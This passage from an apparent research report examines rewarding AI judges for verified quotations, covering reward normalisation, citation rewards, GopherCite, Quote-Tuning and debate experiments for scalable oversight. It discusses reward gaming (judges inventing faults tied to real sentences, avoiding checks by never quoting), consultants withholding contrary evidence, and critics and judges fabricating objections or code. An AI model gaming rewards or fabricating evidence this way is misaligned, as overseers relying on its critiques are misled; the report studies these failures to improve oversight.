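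Because quotations can dominate a group in this way, a developer should check that any improvement comes from better quoting, and not from the variation in reward that quotation scores add to unanimous groups. Gwak and Ritter propose a control for their own rewards that would transfer easily. The program would shuffle the quotation scores among the critiques with right verdicts in each group, and the developer would train a second judge on the shuffled scores. Shuffling keeps the spread of rewards the same but makes it unrelated to which critiques quoted accurately.

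### Changing the normalisation

One way to restore λ's effect is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In the group where all four verdicts are right, the advantages become λ(pᵢ − p̄), so halving λ halves them. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports faster improvement and higher peak rewards after this change. It compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The division gives both groups similar advantages, although the gaps in quality are very different. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also found that dropping the division helped when rewards were graded and noisy, but made little difference when they were sparse and reliable.

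The GDPO experiments, by contrast, favour keeping GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for the right call and another for the required format. With standard GRPO, the model produced the correct format 76.33 per cent of the time. Without the division, it never did, even though the reward for correct calls kept rising in training. The comparable failure for a judge would be better verdicts with no improvement in quoting. None of these experiments involved quotations, so a developer would have to try training with and without the division.

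GDPO normalises each reward separately, computing one set of advantages from V and another from p. It adds them with the chosen weights, then normalises the sums across the whole training batch. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that a reward that is constant within a group contributes zero. When every verdict in a group is right, V is constant, so only the quotation advantages remain, still multiplied by λ. Normalising across the batch doesn't cancel λ as long as the batch also contains groups with mixed verdicts, so λ again controls how much the unanimous groups count.

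This doesn't help D, whose advantage is −0.18 in the original group before the batch step. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) combines the two sets so that the secondary reward can never lift an output above one that the primary reward favours. That would keep D above C whatever the weight, but D's advantage might still not be positive, because the method centres the results again afterwards.

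### Critiques with nothing to quote

When a critique has no quotations, p has no natural value. Setting it to 0 treats D like a critique whose quotations were all invented, which pushes the judge to quote something, however trivial. Setting it to 1 lets the judge avoid the check by never quoting. It also changes the V × p rewards to 0.5, 1, 0 and 1, which happen to match those under the penalty, so D ties with B for first place.

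Zero seems the better default if the critique makes criticisms that call for a quotation. Either a critique that only points out an omission should be exempt, or substitutes for an ordinary quotation, such as a quotation from the user's instruction, should count towards p.

Coverage is also undefined when a critique contains no criticisms. If c is set to 0 in that case, a judge that correctly finds nothing wrong with a response gets no reward under V × c. The easiest way to get one is to invent a fault and attach a real sentence to it, which is what the reward was supposed to prevent. If c is set to 1, a judge can get full credit by praising everything. When the judge compares two responses, the developer could reasonably require at least one criticism of the rejected response without requiring any of the other.

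Zhao and colleagues faced a similar problem with models that should sometimes decline to rely on the evidence. They removed the supporting passages from half the questions in their training data, so the reward program could check whether declining was right. A developer could similarly include responses that people have checked and found free of faults in a judge's training data, and reward the judge for not criticising them.

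### DR Tulu's citation reward

A published reward close to p comes from DR Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter model that searches for sources and writes long, cited reports. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, had the model cite retrieved snippets by identifier. Let I be the set of identifiers cited anywhere in the report and S the set of identifiers that the search tools really returned. The citation-format reward is

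```
R_fmt = |I ∩ S| / |I|   if the report cites anything
R_fmt = 0               if it cites nothing
```

This measure is the share of cited identifiers that exist. Unlike quote validity, it checks labels rather than wording, so it catches an invented source but not a misreported one. It counts each identifier once, however often the report cites it. Shao and colleagues set the score to zero for a report with no citations.

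On its own, this formula has the weakness that lets B win, because one real citation gives R_fmt = 1. The full citation reward is 0.6F + 0.4R_fmt, where F is the average score of the report's claims. A second model scores each cited claim by how well it thinks the cited snippets support it. It gives an uncited claim 0 if it decides the claim needed a source and 1 if it didn't.

A report with ten claims that all need sources earns 0 if it has no citations. One citation that fully supports its claim raises the reward to 0.46, with 0.06 from F and 0.4 from R_fmt. Each further citation of that quality adds only 0.06, so the first is worth more than seven times as much as any later one. Because R_fmt is 0 without citations, a report whose claims need no sources can earn at most 0.6 unless it cites something anyway.

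The reward's effect on the finished model is uncertain. Shao and colleagues trained with GRPO in groups of eight. They switched the citation reward off after 650 steps because it had stopped improving and the calls to the second model slowed training, then switched it back on between steps 3,350 and 4,000 because citation performance had dropped. The drop suggests that citation performance can decline without the reward. However, when they branched a single run into versions with and without the reward, the two performed comparably. A developer who rewards only verified quotations needs no calls to a second model and could leave the reward on without that slowdown.

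In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) adapted this reward and added guards against trivial citations. They multiply the share of valid identifiers by the share of cited claims that have at least four words or similar units and at least 18 characters. They then multiply the result by 0.7 + 0.1d + 0.2n, where d measures how evenly the citations are spread through the report and n rises with the number of distinct valid citations until it reaches 1 at six. The guards are mild, since a single valid citation on a long enough claim still receives between 73 and 83 per cent of the maximum. They also have little effect on the total reward, because the whole format score makes up at most 0.08 of a total of 1.

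A judge's reward could include a similar capped count, for example by multiplying c by the number of verified quotations divided by three, capped at 1. B would then earn a third of its coverage credit, and so would the shortened version of B with a single quoted criticism. But a judge would get less than full credit whenever a response had only one or two faults, which again encourages it to find more.

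### Rewarding single criticisms

Every formula so far produces one number for the whole critique, so all its tokens share the same advantage. Under V × c, critique A's advantage of +1.59 reinforces its two invented quotations as strongly as its two accurate ones. Averaging over many groups should favour accurate quotations, but it is a slow and noisy way to identify which sentence was at fault.

Scoring each claim separately doesn't solve this if the scores are then averaged. DR Tulu's F is an average of per-claim scores, and it goes into a single reward for the report.

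The alternative is to give each criticism its own advantage. The records that the judge writes for the checker mark where each criticism and quotation begins and ends, so the program can match tokens to criticisms. Suppose all of A's tokens start with the verdict-only advantage of +0.58. The program adds 1 to the advantage of each token in a criticism if it finds the quotation, and subtracts 1 if the quotation fails. The two criticisms with accurate quotations then get +1.58, the two with invented ones get −0.42, and the verdict stays at +0.58. Training on this one critique makes the judge more likely to repeat the first two criticisms and less likely to repeat the other two.

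Credit at this level also makes the length of the critique matter less, since B's four unquoted criticisms would no longer lower the credit for its one quoted criticism. The developer would still have to decide how to score an unquoted criticism. If it gets nothing extra, the judge can leave its unsupported complaints unquoted without penalty, and if it gets −1, fair complaints about omissions are penalised too. An invented fault attached to a real sentence would still get the full +1.58.

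## What training for verified quotations did to models that answer questions

Researchers have been training question-answering models to quote or cite their sources since at least 2022. These experiments are the closest evidence of how a quotation reward would affect a judge.

### GopherCite

DeepMind's GopherCite is an early example of this training. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, to answer questions from pages returned by Google Search and to back each answer with a quotation.

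The model writes its claim, then the title of a page, then the quotation. Special symbols separate these parts, so a program can detect when a quotation has begun and switch on constrained decoding, which makes every quotation verbatim. But the model chooses its quotation after writing its claim, and Menick and colleagues do not try to guarantee that the quotation reflects why the model made that claim.

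Constrained decoding can't make a quotation relevant, so the training relied on human ratings for that. Paid raters marked an answer *plausible* if it was a reasonable reply to the question, and *supported* if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They rated one answer supported but not plausible. A user had asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, and the model replied that strawberries are the only fruit that does, quoting a page with those words.

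The researchers first fine-tuned Gopher on answers that raters had marked as both plausible and supported. After only 60 training steps, it copied quotations perfectly about 75 per cent of the time on new examples, even without constrained decoding. They then trained a smaller *reward model* on 33,242 rated pairs of answers to predict which answer a rater would prefer. They used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning and for reranking, in which the system writes many answers and shows only the one with the highest score.

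The table gives the percentage of answers that raters found both plausible and supported. Natural Questions contains mostly short factual questions that people typed into Google, and ELI5 contains questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for explanations.

| System | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher with examples in its prompt, constrained to quote verbatim | not tested | 20.7 |
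| Gopher with examples in its prompt, passage chosen by word overlap | not tested | 42.1 |
| Fine-tuned, one answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Fine-tuned, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (Natural Questions) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| Human-written answer with a passage chosen by an annotator | 83.5 | not tested |

Verbatim quotation achieves little by itself. In the first row, every quotation was exact, yet raters accepted only about a fifth of the answers. In the second row, a program chose the passage that shared the most wording with the answer, and raters accepted twice as many. The quotations were no more exact, so the gain probably came mostly from better-chosen passages, though the two systems also generated their answers differently.

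Reinforcement learning added about ten points when the model gave a single answer, and reranking added more. The test sets had only 115 and 121 questions, so most of these figures have a margin of error of six to eight points. This makes the ranking of the best systems uncertain.

GopherCite also used the reward model to decline questions, replying "I don't know" if the best answer scored below a threshold. When it attempted 70 per cent of the questions, raters accepted more than 90 per cent of its answers on Natural Questions and more than 80 per cent on ELI5.

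A supported answer can still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit false answers, raters found 59.3 per cent of the fine-tuned system's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2 per cent truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The quotation format encourages such answers because hardly any pages state that Red Bull doesn't give people wings, so a model that gave the true answer would have little to quote.

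Menick and colleagues also warn about cherry-picked quotations. A quotation from one study may convince a reader who doesn't know that several other studies failed to replicate its result. The reward model would have trouble detecting this because it received the quotation without the rest of the page. They suggest adding a second model that searches for quotations against the claim, as in a debate.

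### Quote-Tuning

In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) trained models without human ratings to prefer answers that overlap with trusted text. Their method, Quote-Tuning, gives the model no source to read, so the model has to reproduce passages of Wikipedia from memory. A program scores each answer by the share of its 25-character sequences that occur in Wikipedia.

For each training question, the model writes several answers, and the program looks for two of similar length whose overlap scores differ by more than a set amount. It keeps the qualifying pair with the highest average score, or drops the question if no pair qualifies. The researchers then apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other.

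Training raised the overlap score of Llama 2 7B Chat from 34.9 to 54.5 per cent on Natural Questions. On ELI5, the score rose from 26.8 to 41.4 per cent, although all the training questions came from Natural Questions. The score of a related model that continued Wikipedia passages rose from 25.7 to 59.2 per cent. In both the Natural Questions and Wikipedia tests, training raised the score more than picking the answer with the most overlap from 32 written by the untrained model. The answers stayed about as close to the reference answers as before, and scores on four tests of general ability fell by less than two points.

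Without the length condition, the average answer on ELI5 shrank from 179.8 to 154.3 tokens, while with it the length hardly changed. A developer training a judge on pairs of critiques could use the same condition to counter the advantage that quote validity and coverage give to short critiques.

Truthfulness improved too, although the training did not reward it directly. The share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6 to 51.5 per cent. The share that were informative, whether or not they were truthful, fell from 92.0 to 89.5 per cent, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the model declined to answer more often. They attribute the gain in truthfulness to Wikipedia's reliability.

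The overlap score doesn't measure truth, so a false sentence made of familiar phrases can score highly. Before training, the model named LeBron James as the player with the most MVP awards in American professional basketball. After training, it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar and used a phrase from Wikipedia, "won the award a record six times". If the model had written that phrase after James's name, most of the sentence's 25-character sequences would still have matched Wikipedia.

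### GRPO with rewards for evidence

In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO, rewarding both correct answers and good citations. The models cite documents by number, so the experiment does not test copying of text, but it shows how a reward for evidence interacts with a reward for correctness.

A statement that contains the correct answer scores 0.5. A second model then tests whether the cited documents imply the statement, adding 0.5 if they do and subtracting 0.5 if they don't, so a correct answer with a bad citation scores 0. In a second stage of training, the researchers added questions that the documents couldn't answer and a reward for refusing to answer them.

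The combined score is the average of a model's scores for correct answers, appropriate refusals and citation quality. On average, training raised it by 11.5 points for models that reason before answering and by 7.0 points for models that answer directly. But the direct version of Qwen3-4B got worse on ASQA. Its correctness fell from 62.50 to 51.25 and its combined score from 58.19 to 55.53, which implies that its citation score rose from about 69.5 to 74.9.

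Correctness also fell in models that had already learned from GPT-4's answers. On ASQA it dropped by an average of 6.6 or 9.9 points, depending on the earlier training. A version of Qwen3-8B fell the most, from 63.22 to 47.60, while its citation score rose from 76.97 to 94.92. Sim and colleagues suggest that the strict reward made models cautious, so they gave one or two safe answers when the documents contained more. Some of the loss may not be real, because the test requires an exact match and can reject a correct answer over a difference in punctuation.

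Removing the penalty for bad citations made models attempt nearly every question, including those the documents couldn't answer. For Qwen3-8B, the refusal score on QAMPARI, a set of questions whose answers are lists, fell from 67.96 to 22.78. The smaller Qwen3-4B generally did better without the penalty, so a penalty that works for one judge may not suit another.

Some trained models also contradicted their own reasoning. One worked out that Josef Bican had scored the most goals in world football, cited its sources, and then told the user it couldn't find an answer. A judge could likewise write a sound critique of Response B and then choose B. Sim and colleagues tried an extra reward for final answers that followed from the reasoning. This improved agreement between answers and reasoning by 8 per cent on average but lowered the combined score by 1.2 per cent.

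A more encouraging result comes from models that quote scanned documents. In *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) had a model answer a question and quote its evidence. A retrieval program then found the paragraph, table or figure most similar to each quotation. A second model gave the answer a score a from 0 to 5, and scored the retrieved regions from 0 to 5 for relevance, e_rel, and for coverage, e_cov. The reward was

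```
r = (a / 5) × (e_rel + e_cov) / 10
```

A fully correct answer with a relevance of 4 and a coverage of 2 receives a reward of 0.6, and an answer that scores 0 receives nothing, however good its evidence. After GRPO training on about 1,600 questions, the share of responses with both a good answer and suitable evidence rose from 22.4 to 33.8 per cent. The final scoring used a different model from the one that graded responses during training, which makes it less likely that the trained model had only learned to produce what its grader scored highly. The reward favours evidence that bears on the answer but doesn't check whether quotations are verbatim. It multiplies the answer and evidence scores, much like the gates described earlier for judges.

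### What changed inside the models

A model may cite better without relying any more on the text in its prompt. Gupta and Gupta (2026) tested this in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* by giving models prompts that contradicted something they had memorised. When told that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, for example, a model that relies on the prompt answers "Rome".

They trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B in nine ways and counted how often each followed the prompt, leaving out cases where it gave neither the prompt's answer nor the memorised one:

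| Training | Followed the prompt (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.8 |
| GRPO, reward for correct answers | 56.9 |
| GRPO, with a citation reward added | 56.3 |
| Fine-tuning on examples that include conflicts | 62.0 |
| DPO on preference pairs with conflicts | 64.6 |

GRPO that rewarded only correct answers raised the model's score on ordinary questions from 44.2 to 56.3, but hardly increased how often it followed contradictory prompts. DPO raised that rate much more, from 58.6 to 96.4 per cent, on a test that resembled its training data.

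The comparison is between datasets as well as algorithms, because the DPO data contained conflicts and most of the GRPO data didn't. But GRPO gained only 0.8 points even when the researchers used it to train on conflicts and rewarded the prompt's answer. One obstacle was that about 61 per cent of groups on the usual GRPO training questions gave no useful signal, because the rewards within each of those groups were the same. Brief fine-tuning beforehand didn't solve this, and GRPO then added only 0.1 points.

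Gupta and Gupta also disabled the model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, one at a time to see which mattered most. Of the eight most important heads, out of 336, at least seven were the same before and after training in every trained version they examined.

They then measured, in the untrained model alone, how internal activity differed when the model followed the prompt rather than its memory. Adding this difference to the untrained model's activity made it follow prompts more often. The largest adjustment that passed their checks for side effects recovered 35 per cent of DPO's gain without any training. Subtracting the difference from the DPO-trained model's activity removed most of its improvement. They conclude that the successful training largely strengthened an ability the model already had.

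If the same holds for judges, quotation training might make a judge attend more closely to the response, but probably wouldn't teach it the physics it needs to recognise an invented fault. The evidence is indirect, since these models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and were tested on following a text rather than quoting it. Gupta and Gupta also cite other work in which reinforcement learning did improve grounding, using rewards that directly targeted the use of evidence.

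### Which part needed a judgement of support

Menick and colleagues describe their task as having "one mechanical and one human" part. Constrained decoding guaranteed that GopherCite's quotations matched their sources word for word, and human ratings taught it which passages to choose. Quote-Tuning used only the mechanical part and relied on Wikipedia's quality instead of checking each claim. In the GRPO experiments, a second model did the human part, as one did for DR Tulu's claims.

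A reference answer can also replace a live judgement. *GenProve* (2026) computes its reward by comparing a model's evidence with the evidence in a reference answer, including whether each link to a source is a quotation, a compression or an inference. Zhao and colleagues measured how much a model's evidence overlapped with reference evidence. Both methods take little compute during training, but someone has to decide beforehand which evidence is right. For a judge, that would mean collecting criticisms with the faulty passages marked.

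The strongest current models already copy almost perfectly, but their quotations often don't fully support their claims. In the test with clinical guidelines, Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 attached verified quotations to 98.0 per cent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 per cent. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3 and 75.6 per cent. Most of Claude's other quotations supported part of the claim. When the researchers searched the sections Claude had read for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1 per cent, so Claude had usually read the evidence it needed but hadn't quoted enough of it. A reward for verbatim copying would do almost nothing to fix that, and *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that even a reward for faithfulness to the source can teach a model mainly to copy.

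### Supporting a claim and attacking a response

The results on copying should carry over to judges. A response is usually shorter than the web pages GopherCite read, and the judge has it in the prompt, so training the judge to quote accurately should be easy. Sim and colleagues' results are a reason to track verdict accuracy separately during that training. A judge might also become cautious, as their models did, and report only one or two safe criticisms when the response has more faults.

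The gain in truthfulness from Quote-Tuning probably won't carry over to judges. A claim's appearance in Wikipedia is some evidence that it is true, but a verified quotation from a response shows only that the response contains the criticised sentence, not that the sentence is wrong. Judges also often quote text because they have assessed it as false, so quoting more accurately doesn't give them reliable information.

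In one respect, though, a matching quotation proves more in a critique than in an answer. A criticism is partly a claim about what the response says, so the match confirms that part directly, whereas an answer quotes a source only to support some other claim.

The tests of support in these experiments don't fit critiques well either. GopherCite's raters asked whether the quotation was enough to show that the answer was true, and Sim and colleagues used a model that tests whether one text implies another. A judge could quote "Leave the rice on the counter until it is cold" and object that bacteria will multiply. The criticism is sound, but the quotation doesn't imply it, because it depends on knowledge from outside the response. A test of implication would reject it and accept a "criticism" that only restates the quotation, so a judge trained on such a test could learn to paraphrase the response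 instead of assessing it. Only faults that are visible in the words themselves, such as an insult or a contradiction, would pass easily.

A reward model like GopherCite's looks more useful, provided it is trained on rated criticisms. A developer could use its scores to pick the best of several critiques or to delete weak criticisms. Deleting weak criticisms is the closest a judge can come to "I don't know" when it still has to give a verdict. Because the response is usually short, the developer could also give raters and the reward model the full text with each quotation, which would make cherry-picking easier to detect.

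## Debate experiments in which a program marks quotations as verified

Menick and colleagues suggested giving GopherCite a second model that would search for quotations against a claim, as in a debate. Other researchers have run debates of this sort. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question about a story, and a judge who can't read the story, either a person or a language model, decides which answer is right. Both models quote the story, and a program marks each quotation as verified or unverified. The judge only reads the debaters' quotations, whereas the judge in the quotation proposal supplies its own.

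*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed of these experiments. Its strongest model was GPT-4-Turbo, which newer models have surpassed, so the differences between experimental conditions now matter more than the absolute accuracies.

### Where the tool came from

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A judge who would never have found the flaw in an argument may recognise it once an opponent points it out.

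The first tests on QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts, used human debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that debates of one or two turns in these tests did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version in which only the debaters can read the text. In that version, debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did.

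Ansh Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reported more promising results with models as both debaters and judges. Its debates lasted a single turn, and its debaters were trained with reinforcement learning. Khan and colleagues, who ran their debates at around the same time, describe their quotation tool as similar to the one in this update. Their debates lasted several turns and had both human and model judges.

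### How the debates worked

The questions were about science-fiction stories with a median length of roughly 7,000 tokens. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every annotator answered correctly with unlimited time but fewer than half answered correctly after 45 seconds with the text. For each question they kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

Two copies of the same model received the story, and each had to defend one of the answers. They wrote their arguments simultaneously for three rounds, seeing the earlier rounds but not what the other was writing. Their instructions were to state their case first, then criticise the opponent, then reply to the opponent's criticism.

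The debaters put special tags around each quotation. The program searched the story for an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capitalisation. It then replaced the tags with ones meaning "verified" if it found a match, or "unverified" if it did not. It did not check untagged quotations. The judge was instructed to trust only verified quotations. Human judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow.

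For comparison, the researchers also ran *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. The consultant defended the right answer in half the runs and the wrong one in the rest. Model judges tended to favour longer arguments even when those arguments were worse, so the researchers limited debaters to 150 words per argument and consultants to 300. Debate and consultancy transcripts therefore both contained at most 900 words of argument.

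The judges chose the right answer this often:

| What the judge received | Model judges (%) | Human judges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |

A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5 per cent. The human results for debate and consultancy come from 21 paid judges and 47 questions. Human judges without help scored 60 per cent, but on a separate set of 24 questions, so their score is less directly comparable with the debate and consultancy results.

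These debaters were not rewarded for quoting accurately. For each argument, the debater wrote 16 versions, and a second model, which could see the program's marks but not the story, picked the version most likely to persuade the judge. Debaters that Khan and colleagues improved in this way, or by having a critic suggest revisions, used more verified quotations on average than the same models without such help. Weaker debaters invented more of their quotations. So pressure to convince a reader who can see the marks may encourage accurate quoting even without a separate reward for it.

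As selection made debaters more persuasive, judges chose the right answer more often, because the debater defending it gained more than its opponent did. The same selection applied to consultants made judges less accurate.

### Quotations alone, arguments alone, and both

Khan and colleagues then varied what the models could write. In one version the models could only quote the story, in another they could only argue in their own words, and in the standard version they could do both. GPT-4-Turbo served as debater, consultant and judge.

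Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, because a model defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. In both debate and consultancy, it was highest with quotations alone, well above the standard version, which combines arguments and quotations. The researchers conclude that any free text helps the side with the wrong answer. They kept the combination for their main experiments because people find it more natural to read.

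This result is encouraging for a quotation rule, but a critique can't consist of quotations alone. In the debates, the judge could tell from the question and the two answers what each passage was supposed to prove. A judge that only quotes "Eat it within 24 hours" hasn't criticised the response. It also has to explain what is wrong with those words, and it can invent a fault in that explanation.

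The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the program's marks. Limiting debaters to arguments removed both the story's words and the marks on them, and either change could have lowered accuracy.

### Whether judges paid attention to the marks

The researchers tested the marks separately by altering finished transcripts of debates on 150 questions. They either relabelled one debater's verified quotations as unverified or removed the tags, without changing the words.

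These changes made almost no difference with the first version of the judge's instructions. The model judge accepted quotations marked unverified as readily as verified ones, despite instructions not to. Khan and colleagues then explained the marks more explicitly and added advice for the judge to follow while reasoning. After that, accuracy was high when the "unverified" marks were on quotations from the debater arguing for the wrong answer, and low when they were on quotations from the debater arguing for the right one. They still list belief in unverified quotations among their model judges' biases, so some of the problem remained.

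The low accuracy in the second case shows how heavily the improved judge relied on the marks. The debater defending the right answer quoted accurately, but the judge discounted the quotations because of a false label. A judge who can't read the story has little choice but to trust the marks, so any mistake by the checker directly affects the verdict. An exact search that rejects accurate quotations because of formatting, as the one in Anichkov and colleagues' test often did, would hurt honest debaters.

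Human judges relied on quotations too. Of the 16 who answered a survey during the project, 81 per cent said they based their decisions mainly on quotations.

### Why judges still chose the wrong answer

Human judges were wrong in 12 per cent of debates and 22 per cent of consultancies. Khan and colleagues read all 161 of these cases and recorded what had contributed to each error. A single case could have several causes:

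| Contributing cause | Share of wrongly judged debates (%) |
|---|---|
| The debater with the right answer chose poor quotations | 67 |
| That debater didn't respond adequately to its opponent | 26 |
| The right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations | 26 |
| The judge misread the debate or missed important evidence | 25 |
| The right answer required large inferences beyond the text | 14 |
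| The debater with the right answer used unverified quotations | 0 |

In many of these debates, the debater with the right answer didn't use a passage in the story that clearly proved that answer or refuted a claim by the opponent. In others, that debater lost by repeating a quotation from an earlier round. The difficulty was in choosing passages, and misquotation by that debater contributed to none of the errors, so rewarding more accurate copying would probably not have prevented any of them.

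Consultancy failed for a different reason. In 74 per cent of the wrongly judged cases, the judge couldn't get the important evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. The consultant often quoted passages that seemed to support its answer, all of which the program could verify, and avoided those that would have disproved it. When the judge asked for contrary evidence and got none, it couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding some or the story contained none.

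An AI judge's critique resembles consultancy more than debate, since normally nobody argues back. Model judges improved only from 48 to 54 per cent with consultancy, which is a less encouraging precedent than the 76 per cent they reached with debate.

### Debates on other tasks

Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine tasks, using 128 questions from each. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and four models of varying strength judged. In three of the tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, and a tool checked whether the passages they quoted were in it.

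Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. In the three with a hidden article, it also beat a judge that answered without help, but not one that received the article. In the other six, which included mathematics and logic and had no article to quote from, debate gave judges that were weaker than the debaters little or no advantage over answering alone. Stronger debaters again led to more accurate judges, though the effect was smaller than in the earlier experiment.

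Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so they tried letting the consultant choose its side. The judge was then equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen correctly or not. The judge was much better at spotting a wrong choice when the model that chose its side faced an opponent.

### Fabricated objections when the judge can see everything

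*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied a situation much closer to that of an AI judge, but without a quotation tool. One model, the *proposer*, solves a problem. A *critic* reads the solution and agrees or disagrees with it, giving reasons. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the discussion, and decides whether the solution is correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from example grids. Hidden tests and answer grids showed which solutions were correct.

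The experiments tested five pairings of a stronger model, as proposer and critic, with a weaker judge. Performance was the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones. Adding the critic raised this average by 14 to 16 points in three pairings, compared with letting the proposer defend itself unopposed, and made no clear difference in the other two. With simpler instructions for the judge, one of the three gains shrank to about 7 points. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than from later rounds of argument.

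The critics also objected to correct solutions, which Elasky and colleagues call fabricated objections. The middle column below gives these as a share of all the solutions each critic read. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives them as a share of the critic's objections:

| Critic and task | Fabricated objections, % of solutions | Fabricated objections, % of objections |
|---|---|---|
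| Gemini 3.1 Pro, puzzles | 0.8 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, puzzles | 1.7 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, code | 3.5 | 15 |
| gpt-oss-120B, code | 3.0 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 10.7 | 33 |

The two figures for the puzzles are based on only one and two cases, respectively. Every critic more often made the opposite mistake of endorsing a wrong solution. Still, a third of the programs that the weakest critic objected to were correct.

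Elasky and colleagues think fabrication is rarer on the puzzles because several worked examples make a false rule easy to expose. A false account of what a program does can look plausible to a judge that isn't running it. No model worked on both tasks, so differences between the models could also explain the gap. The counts also miss some fabrication, since a critic that rejects a wrong solution for an invented reason counts as correct.

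The transcripts contain both kinds of fabrication. On one puzzle, Opus 4.6, acting as the critic, worked out the correct rule and predicted the same row of numbers as the proposer. It then misread the proposer's row and objected to a 7 where the proposer had written 6. When the proposer quoted the row again, the critic repeated the objection. This is invented text, and an exact search for the critic's version of the row would have caught it, though an approximate search might have missed it.

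On a programming task, a judge overruled a proposer and a critic who both rightly considered the program correct. The judge, Qwen3.5-35B, cited this line:

```
R[prev_node] = next_node
```

It quoted the line exactly but wrongly argued that the line would overwrite the last item in the list when `prev_node` was −1. Python would do this if the assignment ran, but the line just above reads `if prev_node != -1:`, so the program never reaches the assignment in that case.

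Critics made a related mistake when they traced a program step by step and got a step wrong. Between 65 and 85 per cent of the reviewed fabrications on code were of this kind. In one, the critic left out a line that reduced a counter, and so concluded that a correct program would print −1 instead of 3. Checking quotations would not help here, because the critic had left out the line that mattered. Running the program would have shown the correct output.

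Judges also invented text in a response's defence. One program should have printed 1 for the input 0, but it printed 4. The critic pointed to that input but wrongly said that the program would print 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, replied that the code had a special case for zero and printed 1, but the code has no such case. If the judge had been required to quote the special case, the search for the quotation would have failed, but a rule that covers only criticisms would not have required one.

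### When a demand for evidence produces invented evidence

Elasky and colleagues instructed their judges to work through an example themselves, treat the proposer's defence as possibly biased, and, before calling a program wrong, name a specific input that made it fail. Like a quotation rule, these requirements ask for something concrete that others can check. But when the researchers read cases in which Qwen3.5-35B had overruled a correct proposer and critic, they found that it tended to make up the failing input, often with arithmetic errors. They suspect that the instructions encouraged the fabrication they were meant to prevent.

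Removing the strict instructions raised this judge's score by about 8 points when the debate had only a proposer, but changed it little when there was also a critic. The same change lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores by 2 to 7 points, partly because more of its verdicts were in a format the program couldn't read. So the effect of demanding evidence depends on the judge. A developer who makes quotations compulsory should check how often the judge criticises correct responses before and after the change, as well as how often its quotations match.

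The judge also has to examine the evidence it receives. With only a proposer in the debate, gpt-oss-20B checked the solution itself in 82 per cent of its correct verdicts, compared with 31 per cent when there was also a critic. It mostly summarised the critic's claims instead of testing them. These percentages come from a sample that Claude Opus classified without a human check, but the drop is large. A critique can evidently replace the judge's own checking as well as prompt it, and marking each quotation as "verified" might lead the judge to check even less.

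Elasky and colleagues recommend rewarding critics for objections that someone can test, such as a specific input that makes a program fail, rather than for disagreement in general. A quotation makes an objection only partly testable because it identifies the disputed words but not what would show that they are wrong.

### Hidden text and visible text

In the debates about stories, verified quotations were valuable because they showed the judge parts of a text it couldn't otherwise read. An AI judge writing a critique already has the full response, and whoever reads the critique usually has it too. A quotation identifies a passage in the response and confirms its wording, but gives these readers no new text. The gains from debate with hidden text are therefore a poor guide to how quotations would affect critiques. Khan and colleagues found no general benefit from debate when the judge had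 the same information as the debaters. With GPT-4 in every role, debate lowered accuracy on nine of ten benchmarks compared with the best result from the model working alone.

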